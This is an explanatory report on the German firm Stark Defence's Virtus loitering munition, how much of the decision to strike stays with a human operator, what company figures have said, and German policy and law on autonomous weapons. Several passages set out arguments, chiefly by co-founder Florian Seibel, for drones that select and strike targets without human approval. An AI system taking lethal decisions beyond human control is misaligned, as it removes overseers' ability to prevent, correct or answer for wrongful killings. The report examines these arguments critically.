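# Stark Defence on human control of lethal strikes

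## Stark, the Virtus drone and the degrees of human control

Stark Defence is a German arms company based in Berlin. Florian Seibel, Uwe Horstmann and Johannes Schaback founded it in 2024; Horstmann is now chief executive and Schaback chief technology officer. Its main product, Virtus, is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that can circle while a target is sought and destroys itself when it strikes. In February 2026 the company signed a framework agreement with the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. STARK (2026) put the volume at several thousand Virtus systems within two years of qualification, the formal proof that a weapon is fit for service. The first batch, worth €275 million, is to go to the German brigade in Lithuania, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr*, a September 2026 report by the news agency dpa. The same report puts the whole framework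 at €2.9 billion, but Großwald's *STARK Says the First Virtus Deliveries Go to the German Brigade* (2026) pointed out that this figure does not appear in the record of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The approval in February covered €270 million. The Bundeswehr planned first deliveries for late 2026 and wants to equip the brigade from 2027.

The division of work between the operator and the software determines how much of the decision to strike remains with a person. The debate about autonomous weapons focuses on two steps, selecting a target and applying force to it, which diplomats and lawyers call the critical functions. Letting a drone steer itself around a hill troubles few people, but letting it choose which vehicle to destroy is contentious.

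### A Virtus mission, step by step

The fullest public account of a mission is Calibre Defence's *Recce-Strike insights from Quantum Systems and Stark*, an August 2025 interview translated from the German trade outlet hartpunkt. The interviewees were Josef Kranawetvogl of Stark and Matthias Lehna of Quantum Systems, which makes the Vector reconnaissance drone. Both handle their companies' business with the Ukrainian forces, so the account comes from the sellers, although the interviewer also watched unpublished footage of the strike. A Ukrainian squad in the Zaporizhzhia region used a Vector to find a camouflaged Russian self-propelled howitzer and a Virtus to attack it. According to Militarnyi's *Tested in Ukraine*, this was the combat debut of Virtus, which is hard to reconcile with Kranawetvogl's remark that several Ukrainian units had already used the two drones together for many months.

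A few soldiers with one or two pickup trucks set up near the front, sent the Vector over a wood and saw a gun barrel sticking out of the trees. Software may have helped them see it, since a still published with the interview shows a program detecting, and perhaps classifying, a target. The squad then decided to launch without asking a higher command. It also chose the warhead, which soldiers attach just before take-off. The options are a shaped charge for armour and a fragmentation warhead for unprotected targets.

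Virtus takes off vertically, and a crew can have it ready in under ten minutes. Software does most of the flying. The operator plots a route of waypoints, as Forces News' *X marks the spot as Ukrainians keep Russian armour at a distance* describes, and the drone finds its own way between them without satellite navigation, which both armies jam. According to STARK's product page, *VIRTUS*, the drone tracks its own movement through its camera and compares the view with satellite images and known landmarks. The page lists a range of 130 kilometres and a flight time of 75 minutes. Neither drone needs constant steering, and the squad directs both by clicking on one laptop.

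The division of work between the operator and the drone is less clear during the search. According to Forces News, the operator tells the drone what to look for as well as where to go. The Bundeswehr's *Heer testet in Litauen Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) describes a loitering munition as flying to its area, circling there and showing targets to the operator. Over Zaporizhzhia, Virtus had little searching to do because the Vector had already found the howitzer. The operator clicked on the transmitted image to point Virtus roughly towards it, while the Vector, flying higher, relayed the signal. According to the interview, Virtus would have had to search for much longer without that guidance, so it can apparently do some searching by itself. None of these accounts lists the objects its software can recognise or gives an error rate.

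The operator keeps clicking until the onboard AI locks on to the target and takes over for the final approach. The AI can do this from a considerable distance, in this case with only a barrel at the edge of the trees to go by. The interview describes the clicks as a rough guide, which means that the operator indicates the approximate target and the software selects the exact object. This distinction hardly matters for a lone howitzer in a wood, but it matters a great deal when an army truck is parked next to a farmer's truck. It is unclear from the interview whether the screen shows the operator what the software has locked on to, or whether the drone waits for the operator to confirm.

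Other sources do mention approval, but they describe it differently. CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), which reprints a Bundeswehr press text, says that loitering munitions engage targets after the operator decides. Forces News reports that the operator can command the drone to attack or abort once it has spotted a likely target. But a Stark representative showed the drone to the Ukrainian news site Militarnyi at a trade fair in September 2025, and the site's *German Company Stark Defence Presented Virtus Attack Drone, Already Operating at Front* reports that the operator "has the option of manual confirmation before impact". If confirmation is optional, the drone can presumably strike without it. The phrase is a journalist's paraphrase and may be imprecise, so it can't support a firm conclusion. Still, it leaves unclear whether Virtus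 is technically unable to strike without a person's approval, or whether approval is a rule that its users are expected to follow.

Software controls the dive. Stark gives a speed of up to 250 kilometres per hour. At that speed, an operator would have about 14 seconds to notice a mistake if the dive began a kilometre from the target, but the actual distance is not public.

The operator can still call Virtus off before the attack. Forces News mentions an abort command, and the Stark representative said that the drone can fly back. There is no public information on whether the operator can stop it in the seconds after lock-on. Stark's newer drone, Gambit, has human-in-the-loop control that lets an operator abort a mission and recover the aircraft, as DroneXL (2026) reported, but that description does not carry over to Virtus. If Virtus reaches the end of its flight without finding a target,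 it is supposed to crash and explode where nobody is, according to dpa. The agency's report does not explain who picks that place or how anyone knows that it is empty.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases usually describe how much control a person has over a weapon's strikes. With a human in the loop, the weapon strikes only after a person approves that particular strike. With a human on the loop, it can strike by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects targets and strikes them with nobody able to intervene.

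One drone can fit all three categories with the same airframe, camera and warhead. Suppose a Virtus is circling over a wood where the enemy has hidden a howitzer. The camera picks up a barrel, and the software draws a box around it on the operator's screen. If the drone dives only after the operator decides that it is a howitzer and presses a button, the human is in the loop. If one software setting were changed so that the drone started its dive as soon as the box appeared, and the operator had ten seconds to press "abort", the human would be on the loop. If the enemy then jammed the radio link, the drone would still detect the barrel and dive, but the screen would be blank and the abort button would do nothing. The human would be out of the loop without having chosen to be.

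The scene is invented, and only its first version matches what the Bundeswehr describes. But it shows why inspecting a drone's hardware is not enough to determine its category. An inspector would also need to know the software settings, the rules the soldiers follow, and what the drone does when it loses contact.

The International Committee of the Red Cross divides these cases slightly differently. Its 2021 position defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates or launches such a weapon, it triggers its own strike when its sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target, called a "target profile". The user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. By that definition, the imagined drone is an autonomous weapon in both the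 second and third versions, because a match between sensor data and the profile triggers the dive in both. The abort button adds a safeguard but does not change what starts the attack. States still dispute the exact wording of any definition, and a narrower one would exclude the second version.

The first version includes a harder case. Suppose the operator approves the strike and, five seconds later, a civilian car pulls up beside the howitzer. A human was in the loop, but whether the operator controlled the strike depends on what they could see before approving it and whether the drone would still respond to commands afterwards. Those who call for "meaningful human control" want to close this gap between approval and control by requiring that a person understand, foresee and be able to limit what the weapon does.

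In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two researchers in international politics, examined that gap for an earlier generation of these drones. They catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired, and studied their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers advertised most of these weapons as human-in-the-loop, meaning that an operator monitored the system over a two-way data link, had to authorise strikes on the targets it proposed, and could call off an attack. Bode and Watts therefore did not class such drones neatly as autonomous weapons. They contrasted them with the Israeli Harpy, which was built to attack air defences and which many people describe as autonomous.

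Bode and Watts worried about the quality of the control that remained. As drones with sensor-based targeting fly further and stay up longer, it becomes harder to predict where, when and against whom they will use force. Human control over a given strike may then become "more nominal than meaningful". This caution is warranted because Bode and Watts worked from open sources, and they acknowledge that missing data limited what they could learn about how operators exercise control in practice. Their study makes a good case that the advertised label proves little, but a weaker one about how much control operators had lost.

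The study also describes a market that has since changed. In 2023 it found references to AI in only two of the drones in its catalogue, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. Virtus came to market two years later with AI for navigation, recognition and tracking among its selling points. The study recommended, among other things, that states prohibit machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions, because it makes individual decisions harder to predict and explain. Militarnyi's report from the trade fair lists machine learning as part of how Virtus recognises targets. A government that followed the recommendation could hardly buy the drone as described in that report. The worry has persisted since 2023. In *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, an article about Virtus and a competing drone, Höller (2026) noted that some arms control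 researchers have raised concerns about autonomous targeting in loitering munitions.

### Does it hit what the operator chose?

Human control also depends on whether the drone hits the target its operator chose, and the early record of Virtus was poor. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the drone had failed to hit its target in any of four attempts during trials with British and German forces. One drone crashed into a forest in Germany, and another caught fire after an impact in Kenya. Stark replied that crashes are part of how it tests, and that there had been about a hundred during development.

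That is a fair answer about how engineers work, but it doesn't show how accurate the drone was at the time. Later results were better. In December 2025 STARK (2025) announced the first successful strike in Germany by a Virtus with a live German-made warhead. In the week of 9 November 2026 the Bundeswehr ran its own live-fire tests, including key parts of the testing at its weapons test centre in Meppen. Both Virtus and the HX-2, a rival drone from the German company Helsing, passed. Höller reported that the procurement office did not disclose how many shots it fired or how many hit. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the result with the four failures of 2025. Neither drone had completed qualification at that point.

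The tests covered the part of a mission that Virtus flies by itself, from the approach to the target through to the effect of the warhead. A pass is therefore evidence that the software can deliver a warhead to a designated target on a test range, but not evidence about the approval step before the dive or whether an operator can stop the dive. Expectations for real combat are more modest. The Bundeswehr apparently expects an effective hit rate of at least 25 percent, according to hartpunkt's *Näher an die Truppe* (2026). If the true rate were close to that minimum, most of the drones would not hit their targets, and where those drones came down would matter to anyone living nearby.

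Later that month the drones reached the brigade in Lithuania for an exercise. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundeswehr testet taktischen Einsatz von Kamikaze-Drohnen an der NATO-Nordostflanke*, reported around 100 loitering munitions from Stark and Helsing, most carrying plaster instead of explosive. They circled out of sight and then dived on tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, using target data from reconnaissance drones. Soldiers with about a year of training controlled the drones, which the manufacturers' employees had done in earlier trials.

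## What Stark has said about human approval of strikes

Two people are on record about whether a Stark drone should need a person's approval before it strikes: Florian Seibel, a co-founder, in 2024, and Philip Lockwood, a managing director, in 2025. Their remarks are short and easy to conflate. The subject involves four separate questions: whether the drones are technically able to strike without approval, what they do at present, who has the authority to change that, and whether the change would be right. A company can give a reassuring answer to one of these questions without answering the others.

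### The record from 2024 to 2026

Seibel set out his views in *Meet Germany's Lord of the Drones*, an interview by Gian Volpicelli that POLITICO published on 20 June 2024. Seibel, a former army helicopter pilot, was then chief executive of Quantum Systems, which had about 400 reconnaissance drones flying in Ukraine. Stark was still hiring and looking for investors, so he was describing its plans. He said its mission was to build autonomous systems, all of them able to strike.

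Quantum's drones could already pick out possible targets by themselves, but Ukrainian soldiers made the final decision. Seibel thought this norm would have to change. He argued that drones that cannot reach their operators will have to identify targets, tell friend from foe and hit the foes. He deferred to the state on whether to allow this. He said Stark's systems would eventually be able to work without a human in the loop, "but that's not my decision". The company would "prepare the grounds so that it is possible", and if the German government ruled such weapons out, "then they won't be used".

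Lockwood, who previously headed innovation at NATO, spoke to the Financial Times in April 2025, just after Stark unveiled a vertical-launch strike drone called OWE-V, apparently an early name for Virtus. According to OODA Loop's summary of the interview, *Fully autonomous strike drones within technological reach, says German start-up*, he said that drones needing no human approval to pick and hit targets were "not far off". DroneXL also quoted the closest thing to a commitment that anyone at Stark has made so far: "We're not comfortable at this stage reducing those controls."

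Later statements touch on the subject only in passing. In August 2025 Josef Kranawetvogl, who handled Stark's Ukrainian business, described the howitzer strike without mentioning a separate approval step. The unnamed representative who told Militarnyi in September about an "option of manual confirmation" also said that Stark planned to expand the drone's AI libraries so it would recognise targets more accurately. In December another representative told the news agency dpa that Virtus could fly over an area and identify targets. The resulting report, *Successful test of German drone weapon “Virtus”* (2025), lists the intended targets as battle tanks, air-defence missile positions and radar sites.

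Uwe Horstmann, now Stark's chief executive, has talked mostly about procurement. IMI (2026), a German anti-militarist research group, recorded that at a Bundestag hearing in November 2025 he welcomed a law to speed up arms purchases. When the Bundeswehr contract followed in February 2026, Stark quoted him on "trust in innovative companies" and on deterrence, but not on who approves a strike.

STARK also did not mention human approval in its release on a 2026 Bundeswehr exercise with drone swarms, groups of drones that share information and divide up tasks. Kranawetvogl, by then a senior vice president, called networked, AI-enabled weapons "already decisive for the battlefield today". Press releases leave out a great deal, so the omission proves little. It is still strange, because the exercise was meant to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it, and human approval takes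 up some of that time.

The company's website is no more specific. STARK lists "the responsible use of technologies—especially AI and autonomy" among its values but doesn't explain what responsible use requires. Its mission software, Minerva, lets one operator direct several drones. The Minerva page, *AGENTIC C2 SOFTWARE FOR MULTI-DOMAIN OPERATIONS*, says that operators "define mission behavior" and that Minerva keeps the mission going under electronic attack. The page doesn't specify whether defining behaviour means approving each strike or setting rules before take-off for the software to apply.

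No later statement from Horstmann, Lockwood, Kranawetvogl or the third co-founder, Johannes Schaback, about human approval has been found, though one may exist in an interview or a committee session. On the public record, Stark's position at the end of 2026 still rests on a sentence from April 2025.

### How much "at this stage" promises

In that sentence, "those controls" implies that a person had to approve strikes in April 2025. "Not comfortable" describes how the company felt about changing this, and "at this stage" limits that feeling to the time of speaking. If Stark delivered a version of Virtus in 2027 that chose and dived on its own targets, Lockwood would not have broken his word. He named no date or condition for a change, such as a tested error rate or a new law, and did not promise to announce a change.

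Stark could easily write a firm commitment that Virtus cannot dive until a person has approved the specific target, that this holds even when the link fails, and that the company will not sell a version without the restriction. A buyer could check the first two parts on a test range, and journalists could hold the company to the third.

Still, Lockwood had some reason to be cautious. He expected the technology soon, and his company's customers might ask for it, so he had no way to keep a promise of "never". His hedged answer was probably more honest. It also fits what Seibel had said ten months earlier, which amounted to a plan to build the capability and wait for permission to use it.

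If the remark in Militarnyi is accurate, then five months after Lockwood spoke, confirmation before impact was optional for the operator. Either Stark had loosened the controls by then, or the controls Lockwood had in mind never included compulsory approval.

Seibel's answer, that governments decide, sounds firmer than Lockwood's because it refers to an authority outside the company. But Stark sells to more than one government, and a German rule for the Bundeswehr would not by itself bind Ukrainian units, which already fly Virtus. Stark limits its customers to NATO members and their closest allies, but that does not restrict how they use the drone. The German government could try to attach conditions to exports, since German law requires a licence to export weapons of war, but Seibel spoke only of what the government might forbid.

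The rules may change in Britain, whose forces took part in trials of Virtus in 2025. British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and engaging targets. In May 2026, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that some officials want that involvement to be optional. *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the article, reports that Al Carns, the armed forces minister, insisted on a human in the loop but indicated that machines might make targeting decisions in exceptional circumstances. If Stark's policy is to let governments decide, its drones could operate under different rules in Lithuania and with British forces.

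Seibel called the decision the government's while also trying to influence its views on drones. In the POLITICO interview, he mentioned a meeting that same evening with General Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior soldier, to argue that the next war would be "all about drone warfare". Lobbying of this kind is legal and ordinary.

### Seibel's case for drones that strike by themselves

Seibel argued that jamming cuts drones off from their operators, that adversaries will build autonomous weapons whatever Europe does, that democracies with fewer soldiers need robots to make up for the shortfall, and that machines may tell targets apart better than people can.

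By 2024, Russian jamming had convinced him that remotely piloted drones were becoming less effective, and later reports support this view. IMI relayed a Bloomberg report in which three people said jamming near the front had cut the link between Helsing's HX-2 and its human operators.

A drone without a link does not have to choose its own target. According to POLITICO, Quantum's reconnaissance drones flew to a place without jamming and sent their findings from there. A second drone can relay the signal, as the Vector did over Zaporizhzhia. An attack drone can also fly back without striking its target.

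The most useful alternative is to let the drone home in on a target that a person chose before the link failed. The operator sees a tank on the screen and approves the strike, and the software stores the tank's appearance and position. If the link then drops, the drone continues only to that tank. A person has still selected the target, and the software only has to track it. SWP (2021), a Berlin foreign-policy institute, similarly distinguished automatic missile defences from lethal autonomous weapons because a person has defined the target clearly enough beforehand and the defences work only in a very limited setting.

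This option covers much of what Seibel wants, but not all. It does not help if jamming begins before anyone has seen a target, and a drone on a 100-kilometre flight could travel most of the way before anyone sees one. It also gets worse the farther the drone is from its target when it loses its link. Stark's figures for range and flight time imply an average speed of about 100 kilometres an hour, so a drone ten kilometres away needs six minutes to arrive. By then, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour would be four kilometres away, and a bus might be standing where the truck had been. This matters less for a dug-in howitzer, although civilians can still walk up to it.

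Tracking can also fail. If a tracker switches from a tank to the vehicle beside it while the link is down, nobody can correct it. The German newspaper Welt, quoted by IMI, reported that about 15 percent of one Ukrainian unit's HX-2 drones were either shot down or failed because of faulty target tracking. The figure doesn't separate the two causes, and the HX-2 is made by Helsing, not Stark.

Stark is working on this last stretch of the flight. Its job advertisement *Autonomous Systems Engineer (All genders)* asks for someone to develop "terminal autonomy" and closed-loop terminal guidance, in which the drone corrects its final approach from its own sensor readings. Engineers need the same skills to guide a drone into a target whether a person chose the target or the drone found it alone, so the advertisement doesn't show which Stark intends.

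Seibel's point about adversaries is partly a forecast. He told POLITICO that Europe has to start work on war robots itself "if we don't want our kids to fight Chinese war robots". Lockwood similarly expected Russia and China to have no "concerns about how these systems are used". But democracies use such weapons too. The Financial Times reported that Ukraine uses the Saker Scout, a drone that searches by computer vision and can locate and strike 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry.

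Anna Hehir, who headed work on autonomous weapons at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, answered Seibel in the same article. She said that major powers once believed they needed biological weapons to counter those of their enemies, and that the world needs similar foresight now. The comparison shows that states can give up a weapon that their rivals might build, but it is weaker evidence that they will. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly continued its programme. Autonomous drones are more useful on a battlefield than biological weapons, and easier to hide because the forbidden part may be a software setting.

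Although rivals will build such weapons, Seibel still has to show that an army that keeps human approval would lose to one that does not. That may be true where jamming is heavy, but much less so where links hold. The Ukrainian squad that attacked the howitzer with Virtus kept a person clicking on the target for most of the approach, and nobody in that account suggested that this prevented the strike.

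Seibel wants robots "to cope with our reduced numbers of fighters". That shortage is a good reason to automate the flying, but it is a reason to drop human approval only in massed attacks, because flying and searching take far more of a soldier's time than approving does. Suppose one operator has ten drones in the air and needs a minute to judge each target. The judging takes ten minutes if the targets appear over an hour, but if all ten appear at once, the last drone waits nine minutes and its target may be gone. Airbus (2026) describes the same division in its own drone software, which takes over flight guidance and basic tactics while the operator "must provide the final authorisation".

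Seibel claimed that autonomous weapons "can make much smarter decisions" and so reduce harm to civilians, but he gave no error rates. He compared the doubters to people who distrust self-driving cars. However, enemy soldiers hide tanks under nets and build decoys, whereas other drivers don't usually try to fool a car's cameras. *Humanity in War*, an article in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, questions whether autonomous weapons can uphold the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants. It also warns that criminal law was not made for such machines, so either nobody answers for a wrongful death or the blame falls on a user who had little influence over it.

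Better software might one day resolve the doubts about accuracy, but Hehir's reply to Seibel does not depend on them. She said that if military AI became more precise than any human, it would need even stronger checks, because someone could use it for "targeted killings" of people with particular characteristics. The accuracy that makes a machine useful for recognising tanks would make it more dangerous if someone used it to identify and massacre members of an ethnic group.

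Another objection concerns dignity. According to an essay from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, letting algorithms carry out killings on a large scale, outside self-defence, reduces people to objects, whether they are civilians or combatants whom the laws of war allow an army to kill. The essay concedes that this may make no difference to the dead. The objection will not persuade readers who think that only the number of wrongful deaths matters, and for them the dispute is still about error rates.

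Seibel's premises also support different policies. Jamming would justify a narrow exception to human approval for drones that have lost their link and otherwise could not strike at all. If machines decide better than soldiers, it would make sense to remove human approval even when the link works. Lockwood's "at this stage" is compatible with either policy.

### How other manufacturers put it

Helsing, another arms maker, has stated that no machine in its system makes decisions. That is more categorical than anything from Stark, although it depends on what counts as a decision, since software that holds a camera on a moving tank is constantly choosing what to follow. However, Benjamin Tallis of Helsing compared autonomy to the way commanders delegate tasks, with machines receiving bounded ones, according to Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a summary of a panel discussion.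 Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE replied, in effect, that this was too simple, because AI reorganises how an organisation reaches decisions.

Airbus's sentence about final authorisation is a better model for a commitment because it specifies who must do what, so evidence could prove it wrong. However, it is marketing copy, and a later edition could drop it. Quantum Systems, Seibel's other company, takes an even softer position. EIN Presswire's *For the best outcomes, both autonomous machines and humans should do what…* (2026) identifies Vito Tomasi as managing director of Quantum Systems' British arm. He apparently wrote the article in The Independent that calls meaningful human control "crucial". The article describes humans supplying judgment "when needed", but doesn't specify who decides when that is.

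Rheinmetall, a German maker of tanks and ammunition, went furthest when its chief executive called in June 2026 for a ban on weapons that strike without human control. The company has an interest in such a ban, which would probably cost it less than a firm that depends on drones, and Armin Papperger, as chief executive in 2025, had insisted that drones were "not a game-changer". But unlike a company's promise, a ban would also bind competitors, which would address part of Seibel's worry about falling behind, at least among states that joined it and kept to it.

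## German policy on human control, tested on a lost link and a swarm

Seibel left the German government to decide whether to allow strikes without human approval, and the government has since partly answered. It still rejects weapons that nobody controls, but it no longer holds that a person must take part in every use of a weapon. It has not specified which steps of an attack only a person may take.

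### From the 2020 answer to the 2026 guidelines

In 2020 the German government told the Left party's parliamentary group that a human must decide on, control and be responsible for the use of a weapon, including its limits and conditions, and that the decision to use lethal force in particular must stay with a person. Eckert (2026) compared the government's later statements with this answer in *Autonome Waffen*, an article for the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV.

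The 2020 answer did not explain how a person should exercise that control. In *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021) found the same gap in the international debate. Most participants agreed that people must keep a decisive role in military killing, but it was unclear what this required in practice.

The German Defence Ministry planned a concept to clarify how far autonomous weapons may operate without human control, according to Table.Briefings' *AI in weapon systems* (2025). The resulting guidelines took effect on 9 April 2026. Table.Briefings' *AI guidelines* (2026) reported on them in late May, and the ministry released a public version in August. The public version is "largely" based on a classified one, so soldiers may be working with rules that outsiders cannot read.

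Shortly before the guidelines took effect, the government answered questions about drones and loitering munitions from the AfD, a far-right opposition party. In its reply, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), it rejected fully autonomous weapons beyond human control and said it was seeking an international ban on them. It wanted rules instead for weapons with autonomous functions that remain under human control. Whether a weapon would be banned or regulated therefore depends on what counts as human control.

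BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the ministry's guidelines, says human control is "not to be equated with human interaction". People take part in selecting and engaging targets "whenever possible", but not every use of a weapon requires them to. How much they take part depends on the setting. Less may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

For a drone like Virtus, "whenever possible" could mean that the army must build and use its drones so that a person can approve each strike, and may make an exception only when this fails. It could also mean that the requirement no longer applies when jamming makes it impossible for a person to take part. The public version does not make clear which reading is right.

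The ministry also lists conditions that it and France believe ensure human control. People must have suitable training, understand how the weapon works and how its surroundings affect it, and be able to judge its reliability. They must set its rules of engagement and define the mission precisely, including its objective, types of target, duration and area. They must test the weapon, review its legality, use it only within a responsible chain of command, and answer for the decision to use it.

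This list is demanding, but it does not require a person to approve each strike, and it covers types of target rather than particular targets. A commander who sent a Virtus to look for tanks in a given valley for the next 40 minutes could meet the conditions without ever seeing the tank the drone hit.

The ministry's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon is also narrow. It covers only weapons whose primary purpose is to use lethal force exclusively against people, and which perceive, assess, decide, act and learn without any human influence or control. A Virtus that found and attacked tanks by itself would not meet this definition, because its targets would be vehicles and a soldier would have launched it with instructions. It would be an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition. If states banned only weapons that meet the ministry's definition, such a drone would remain legal.

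CORRECTIV asked the ministry what this means in practice, Eckert reported in September 2026. A spokeswoman said the decision to use military force "remains with humans", but the role of partly autonomous functions depends on the individual case. The ministry gave two examples. Once a person had released a ship's defences, they could fight off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves. Weapons could also lay down suppressive fire on enemy positions without further human interaction, to rescue isolated soldiers.

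Navies already use automatic defences against missiles, and civilians are rarely in a missile's path. The rescue is more troubling because it involves suppressive fire, which is meant to stop enemy troops from shooting back. It is therefore aimed at places where people are, and on land some of them may be civilians. The spokeswoman did not say which decisions a person must always make between finding a target and assessing the strike.

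Eckert also found that Germany had argued at the UN talks in Geneva that a person does not need permanent, direct control over a weapon. This position is compatible with Germany's call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons only because it defines those weapons so narrowly.

German policy has changed since 2020, though perhaps less than CORRECTIV suggests. The old answer already referred to deciding on a weapon's use "with its limits and conditions", which could describe a mission as well as a single strike. The ministry now openly accepts uses in which nobody takes part in selecting or engaging the target. The Bundeswehr (2026) still tells the public that people will go on making the important decisions, with AI in support. Both positions can be true if the important decision is the one to start the mission.

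The ministry can also revise its guidelines. It asks its staff to keep reviewing ethical principles, adapt them where necessary, and take account of how norms shift "in times of crisis and conflict". It also wants them to weigh the risks of not using AI, including inferiority to an enemy. These are sensible considerations for a defence ministry, but they make the guidelines a weak guarantee of human control in a war with heavy jamming and too few soldiers.

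### Which requirements are law

On 6 November 2026 the Bundestag's research service completed a 23-page paper on human control of autonomous weapons. A member of parliament commissioned the paper, which does not represent the Bundestag's view. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) examines when a person's part in the decision to attack amounts to effective and legally sufficient control.

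According to the passages of its answer published by Wiegold (2026) in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, autonomous functions are not unlawful in themselves, and the law does not prescribe which decisions a person must take part in. An attack must comply with the laws of war whether a person or a machine decided on it. How much human intervention this requires depends mainly on the capabilities of the weapon.

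The paper sets out five criteria for effective control: understanding the system, predictability, supervision, effective means of intervention and attribution of responsibility. These are proposals for what human control should mean in practice and, unlike existing rules, they do not bind Germany.

| Requirement | Status |
|---|---|
| Distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm proportionate, take precautions | Binding international law |
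| Review the legality of a new weapon | Binding under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions |
| Ensure human judgement and control appropriate to the context | Political commitment made in Paris in 2025, and an internal rule of the Defence Ministry |
| The five criteria for effective control | Proposals, although some overlap with existing law |
| Special limits for a drone that has lost its link | Proposals |

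The overlap matters most for responsibility. States already answer for violations by their forces, and courts can punish individuals for war crimes. It is less clear how these rules apply when a software error causes the violation. When the AfD asked who would be responsible if such an error led an autonomous system to attack civilians, the German government replied that it could assess this only case by case.

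The guidelines are also unclear about responsibility. Under the Franco-German conditions, people are responsible for using the weapon, but in a passage on documentation, BMVg requires a clearly named "responsible person or system component" for every decision. This is probably meant to help engineers trace faults, since a component can't be held legally responsible. It would still be safer to require a person's name for any decision to strike.

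Understanding and predictability depend on testing. The ministry's guidelines call for accepted error tolerances and, for high-risk AI, a set of tests the system must pass without failure. After retraining, people who were not directly involved in developing the system must revalidate it. Stark planned to expand the AI libraries of Virtus, and the revalidation rule would matter there because a drone that recognises new objects may also make new mistakes.

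An operator who watches a drone's camera picture is supervising the drone, but however good the picture is, the operator has no effective means of intervening if the abort command arrives after the drone has hit.

Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the paper. Monroy (2026), in *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law*, wrote that it casts doubt on the lawful use of the roughly 100 loitering munitions then under test and on the government's promise to keep humans in control. His headline went further and described autonomous functions as "incompatible". That contradicts the paper, which concludes that such functions are not unlawful in themselves. His narrower doubt is fair, because the paper makes lawfulness depend on how a weapon performs, and the public knows little about how these drones perform.

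Wiegold noted that the paper concerns autonomous weapons in general and considered the Bundeswehr's loitering munitions comparatively unproblematic. He reported that a person has so far supervised how the munitions acquire and assign targets, although the software does much of this itself and the operator only confirms or approves the steps. This is better evidence of a human in the loop in the Bundeswehr than anything Stark has published, but it describes current practice, and "so far" leaves open that this may change.

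In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, the legal scholar Marxsen (2026) examined what international law and the German constitution require of such weapons. He concluded that their use raises fundamental, unresolved questions. States had neither banned fully autonomous weapons nor agreed a convention on AI in weapons, and "relevant human control" still needed a more precise definition. Marxsen therefore urged Germany to press hard for international regulation.

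The government sees less of a gap. In November 2026 it told parliament that armed unmanned systems fall under the same constitutional and international rules as other weapons, according to the Bundestag's *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026). That is correct, since the duty to spare civilians does not depend on what carries the warhead, but it does not help a soldier decide how long an approval stays valid. Marxsen calls for precision on questions of this kind.

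The German constitution also requires the Bundestag to mandate each armed deployment of the Bundeswehr. The federal government argues that the Bundestag can influence the rules of engagement through the framework it sets in that mandate. Members could, in principle, use the mandate to insist on human approval. According to the Bundestag's *Linke fordert Verbot und Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), the Left party asked the government in November to seek a legally binding international ban on and regulation of autonomous weapons systems.

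The AfD also asked how Germany prevents foreign buyers from using software updates to turn exported drones into fully autonomous weapons. The federal government answered that it examines each export individually, including the intended use in the recipient country. This check happens before delivery, but a buyer could install an update years later.

### Five minutes without a link

Suppose an operator sees an enemy tank at the edge of a village and approves a strike. The drone is 10 kilometres away and cruising at 120 km/h when jamming cuts its link. It reaches the tank five minutes later, and nobody can call it off during that time. This example is hypothetical and does not describe how anyone uses Virtus.

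The operator approved the strike based on what the screen showed five minutes before impact. In that time a person can walk about 400 metres, and a car at 50 km/h can cover about four kilometres. To rule out a civilian car next to the tank at the moment of impact, the operator would have needed to know the traffic across more than 50 square kilometres. If the link had failed one kilometre from the target, the remaining flight would have lasted 30 seconds and the area would have been about half a square kilometre, which a reconnaissance drone might plausibly watch.

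The approval is therefore more reliable for a dug-in howitzer than for a tank in a village, because the tank's crew may have surrendered in the meantime or residents may have come out of their cellars.

Armies have long used weapons that they cannot recall, such as artillery shells, and some cruise missiles fly for much longer than five minutes. This is a good argument against treating every lost link as unlawful. However, a shell lands roughly where the gunner aimed it, while a drone that follows a moving tank may strike in a place the operator never looked at. Accurate tracking makes the outcome worse if the tank drives into the market square.

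The laws of war also require an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. With the link down, the operator cannot learn this or cancel the attack. The judgement about the target and civilian harm therefore has to come before the approval and cover the whole flight.

The Bundestag paper takes a similar approach. As Wiegold quotes it, losing the ability to intervene does not by itself make human control meaningless. The paper relays several proposed conditions. The drone must be limited to a specific target that someone identified beforehand, rather than working from a general target profile. The area and time in which it acts alone must be "extremely" tight. If it leaves the area or runs out of time, it must reliably deactivate itself or return to base. Its behaviour must stay predictable if a sensor fails.

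The drone in the example meets the condition about a specific target. It is doubtful that five minutes is tight enough, though the quoted passages give no time limit. An army could set a limit by making approvals expire. If an approval expired 30 seconds after the link failed, the drone could finish its attack if it was one kilometre from the target, but would have to break off if it was ten kilometres away.

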